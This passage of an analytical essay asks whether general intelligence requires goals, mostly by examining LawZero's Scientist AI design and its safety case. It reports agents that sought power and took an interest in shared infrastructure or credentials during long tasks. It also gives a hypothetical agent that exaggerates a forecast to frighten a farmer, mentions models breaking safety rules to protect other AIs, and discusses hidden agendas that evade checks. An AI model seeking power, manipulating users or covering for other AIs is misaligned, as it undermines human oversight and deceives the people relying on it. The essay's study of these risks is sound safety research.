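The incident also suggests that an argument about risk may not need objectives that last from task to task, because an objective that ends with the task can still make power worth seeking if the task is long enough. Carlsmith's example is an AI with ten minutes for a coding task, but some of OpenAI's agents had days, and 66 of the 100 agents in METR's sample were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials.

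Cotra goes further and says that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident feels to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Her judgement depends partly on future agents trying to hide from people, which these agents seldom did.

The incident doesn't show that general intelligence requires lasting objectives, or any objectives at all. OpenAI had trained these models to complete tasks, given them tools and set them a goal, so it isn't surprising that they pursued it. An equally capable system with different training might not pursue a goal it was given. If anything, the incident counts slightly against the need for lasting objectives, since the agents found previously unknown weaknesses in real software and organised hundreds of other agents, yet apparently had no aim beyond the evaluation.

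## Scientist AI, a design for intelligence without goals

An AI that could answer questions at an expert level in every field without having any objectives would refute the claim that general intelligence requires a planning agent. The most developed plan for such a system is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 feature article, Yoshua Bengio launched the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero is now trying to build Scientist AI.

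Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals to be dangerous. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only through the probabilities it gives people. They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. For example, a chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to give accurate probabilities for what a photograph shows has no such preference, unless its designers give one kind of object double weight.

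### Theories and answers

The design has two parts. The *world model* proposes theories, which are statements of cause and effect that would explain the data. It favours theories that are short and fit the data well:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

The *inference machine* takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability of Y. It averages over the theories instead of relying on the best one:

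P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(theory | X, data) × P(Y | X, theory)

No computer could add up every possible theory, so neural networks would learn to approximate both calculations.

Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how the world works is usually much simpler than answering questions about it. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. If the world model can learn the world's equivalent of those rules from limited data, it can generate as many practice questions for the inference machine as computing power allows.

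Suppose the temperature reading in a grain bin has been rising for a week. One theory is that mould is heating the grain, and another is that the thermometer is faulty. The second theory takes two more bits to describe, so it starts with a quarter of the first one's weight. If mould would produce these readings 30% of the time and a fault would produce them 40% of the time, the odds are 4 × 0.3 to 1 × 0.4, or three to one in favour of mould. The farmer asks how likely the grain is to spoil within a month.

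| | If it's mould (75%) | If it's the thermometer (25%) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans off | 80% | 4% | 61% |
| Fans on | 20% | 4% | 16% |

Scientist AI would only report the 61% and 16%, and the farmer would decide whether to pay for the electricity to run the fans. A planning agent with the objective of saving the grain could make the same predictions, but it would then switch on the fans. If it couldn't control the fans, it might report 99% instead of 61% to frighten the farmer into acting sooner.

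### Keeping preferences out of the training

Bengio attributes the unwanted goals of today's agents to imitating people and being rewarded for results. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that training an assistant to please its users amounts to training it to choose answers for their effects. The design therefore changes both the training data and how the network is scored during training.

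Before training, a program would label each piece of data as either a fact or a claim. Only measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would count as facts. Everything else would be recorded as something somebody said, with the source and date. For example, the data might record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The network would accept that the society said this, but estimate separately whether it is true. Similarly, a story in which a robot begs its owner not to switch it off would be evidence about the author, not an example of how to answer.

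Training would then score the network only on how close its probabilities came to those Bayes' rule gives for a fixed set of data. Nothing that happened after the network answered a real user could affect its score in that round of training. Developers also couldn't use what happened after release to choose between versions of the network, and the network would keep no memory between questions. Only one set of probabilities gets a perfect score, so a perfectly trained network couldn't pick an answer for its effects. The exception is a question that assumes something impossible, because all answers to it are equally good. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system refuse such questions.

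### What the safety case proves

In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal safety case for the part of Scientist AI that answers questions, which LawZero now calls the Predictor. In the safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor.

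The designers assume that a guardrail around the Predictor checks each answer before the system releases it. They name a harm H, such as the system escaping human oversight, and the Predictor estimates the probability of H with and without the release. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by a set threshold or more. The log-odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of H. An answer that raised the probability from 1% to 1.5% would add 0.41 to the log-odds.

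A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind this check, using it would raise the log-odds of H by more than some overall limit. The main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised networks are sorted into narrow bands by their training score, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

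The proof takes only a few lines. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most C × R, so the overall dangerous share is also at most C × R. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but don't prove it.

Bengio and colleagues' argument about R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor checking the messages of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They call these numbers illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But such mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A Predictor that had learned to mistake flattery for kindness might approve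 all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and if one such flaw explained every mistake, the share would be 1%.

The argument about C is that training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by looking for dangerous networks among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, though finding none wouldn't prove it. Randomly initialised networks almost never score well, so researchers can't estimate R for the good scores that matter most by random sampling alone.

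Bengio and colleagues also define mathematically what it means to have no preference about the future. In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right along a line at random, and the Predictor's forecasts affect the odds. A Predictor that meets the definition can't steer the marker to +5 from every position, because any push it gives on one side of zero must be mirrored on the other. It could still steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image. The definition therefore rules out more in a world with more such symmetries.

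| Part of the case | Status |
|---|---|
| The limit C × R | Proved, if training multiplies the dangerous share by at most C |
| Exact Bayesian answers show no preference between equivalent futures | Proved |
| C and R are small | Argued informally |
| The Predictor approaches the Bayesian answers with enough computing power | Assumed |
| The program that labels facts and claims | Described by its requirements, with no finished algorithm |
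| The check works over a long period of use | To be shown for each use |
| Misuse, honest mistakes, agents built around the Predictor, several Predictors interacting | Outside the case |

The entry about long periods of use matters because small increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the system releases 100 answers, each of which adds 0.05 to the log-odds of harm. Every answer passes, but if the effects add up, a 1% probability of harm rises to 60%. The safety case suggests giving the system an overall risk budget to divide among its answers, but leaves the details to future work.

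### What LawZero has built so far

The safety case reports no experiments. The 2025 proposal relies partly on GFlowNets, networks that learn to produce theories in proportion to their probability. Researchers had already used GFlowNets to propose causal models, but only for short theories in particular fields.

LawZero (2026) announced in July that it would use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. In November, Be Giant still described Scientist AI as a system that researchers were building. There is therefore no trained Scientist AI to compare with the leading agents in ability.

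A simpler version may come first. Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt an existing language model to check the actions of other AIs, and Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents this checking as the main use of the design. But the full Predictor has to learn from scratch, because a language model has already learned to imitate people. Good results from an adapted model would therefore be only indirect evidence for the full design.

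### Searching for explanations

Finding a good theory means searching among an enormous number of possible ones. Bengio and colleagues compare the task to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. You can guess where the next one is from those you have already found, but you can never be sure you haven't missed one. They propose starting the system with the theories scientists already have.

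Scientist AI searches among theories rather than actions, so its search isn't planning, though a critic might say that anything able to search this well must be an agent. The search fits Yudkowsky's definition of an optimisation process, so a working Scientist AI would be a powerful optimiser without being a planning agent.

Choosing experiments is harder to reconcile with the design. The proposal includes a network that suggests experiments based on how much they would reduce uncertainty about the theories. In the grain bin example, the uncertainty between mould and a faulty thermometer is 0.81 bits. A reliable second thermometer would remove all of it, while next week's weather forecast would remove none. A system that compares the two is planning, even though a person buys the thermometer. Its objective is to learn which theory is right, and that objective ends once the question is answered.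 Bengio and colleagues would rule out experiments that tamper with the source of the information and have another copy of the system check the rest for danger.

The search might also produce a hidden agent by accident. Bengio and colleagues reply that a theory with a secret agenda would be longer, and that ten extra bits reduce its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. This is a good answer for theories the world model writes out, but it doesn't directly cover the weights of the network that answers the questions. According to the safety case, an agent could in principle hide there, giving coherent explanations while understating certain dangers, but C and R make this unlikely. The Sokoban network shows that training can produce a planner that nobody designed, but planning improved that network's score. A secret agenda wouldn't improve the Predictor's score and would use up some of its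 capacity.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Another problem is that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, which Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores through a story about a prediction machine. Suppose everyone trusts a machine that forecasts the probability that a bank will fail this week. If the forecast is below 50%, customers stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it is 50% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%.

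Both 5% and 99% are then accurate forecasts, but 99% scores better because its average surprise is 0.08 bits, compared with 0.29 bits for 5%. Training that rewards the machine for accuracy after publication will therefore favour the forecast that ruins the bank. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) considers a machine that treats itself as separate from the world it predicts. Such a machine wouldn't deliberately work out how to influence people, but training would still reward it for alarming forecasts.

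Scientist AI's training would remove that reward, because the fate of the bank could never affect the score of the network that made the forecast. Users could also ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. For forecasts that people will see, Bengio and colleagues require the published probability q to be one that the Predictor would still give after taking the publication into account:

q = Q(Y | X, the system publishes q)

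Here Q is the Predictor's estimate. Both 5% and 99% meet this condition, so the surrounding program has to choose between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful one. Some questions have no consistent answer. For example, drivers who believe a forecast of a traffic jam may stay at home and prevent it. In such cases, the program publishes the forecast that comes closest to being consistent.

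This is a good answer to the worry that the Predictor would steer events for its own benefit. But the program still steers events, because it chooses between a calm week and a bank failure by comparing their consequences. The design moves this choice from the network, where nobody could see it, to a rule that people can read and argue about.

The solution also requires unusual discipline from developers. A company that sells forecasts would naturally keep whichever version had been most accurate in use, but this would again reward self-fulfilling forecasts. Under the safety case, developers may not choose versions this way, though they may include the bank's failure as an ordinary fact in the data for a later version.

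### Predicting people who plan

A system that predicts people well has to predict people who have goals. In *Simulators*, a 2022 essay, the pseudonymous writer janus compares a language model to a simulator, which can produce characters with different goals without sharing them. This distinction supports Bengio's design, but a danger remains, because a simulated character can still act on the world through the words the model writes.

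Bengio and colleagues consider this one of the main problems with current models. A prompt can lead a model to imitate the kind of person who lies to protect themselves. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this imitation may explain behaviour that doesn't help with the user's task, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs.

Labelling claims as claims should make the Predictor less likely to answer as such a character. If someone asks whether a drug is safe, it should estimate whether the drug is safe, not what a salesman would say. But it must also be able to estimate what the salesman would say. The safety case points out that a good Predictor would still contain everything a language model needs. Someone could ask how likely each possible next word is in a given person's message, pick a word according to those probabilities, and repeat. The resulting text would imitate that person,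 including their goals.

To predict a chess grandmaster's next move, the Predictor may have to look several moves ahead, as the grandmaster does. Bengio and colleagues accept that even an ideal Predictor may contain models of malicious agents, but say that this doesn't make the Predictor itself a malicious agent. The distinction is reasonable as long as the modelled agent's goals affect only the predictions about that agent. If those goals also affected the answer about the drug, the Predictor would no longer be honest in the way the safety case requires.

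### Asking what to do next

Bengio and colleagues also describe how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A short program could ask what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, add the result to the next question and repeat. In the grain bin example, the program would only have to compare 61% with 16% and switch on the fans. This is the old problem that tools easily become agents, and a better Predictor would make a more capable agent.

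Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of the system check each question and answer for danger. This would stop some users, but not someone who had their own copy and could remove the check. Bengio and colleagues say technical measures won't be enough, and also call for laws and international treaties.

The safety case doesn't rule out agents entirely. It allows a surrounding program to run experiments and use tools, with its goals written where people can inspect them. For example, *AI Safety* describes an agent that proposes installing a software patch, while the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences of such actions. The complete system would be a planning agent, but its most intelligent part would have no goals of its own.

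### What a working system would refute

A trained Predictor would count against the necessity claim only if it matched the best agents on a wide range of difficult questions, including new ones that it couldn't answer from its training data. Researchers would also have to search its internal activity for hidden goals and find none. Such a system would refute the claim that general intelligence requires lasting objectives, and therefore the claim that it requires a planning agent.

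A working Scientist AI wouldn't show that general intelligence is possible without planning. The system might plan experiments, and it might have to look ahead to predict what people who plan will do. It would still contain a world model.

Nor would it remove the demand for agents, and a working Predictor would give developers a better component to build them from.

A failure would be harder to interpret. If LawZero's system turned out much weaker than the leading agents, the reason might be that intelligence needs goals, that the approximations were poor, or that LawZero had far less money and computing power than its rivals. A fairer test would be to train two systems with the same data and computing power, one as a Predictor and the other to achieve results, and compare their answers to the same questions.
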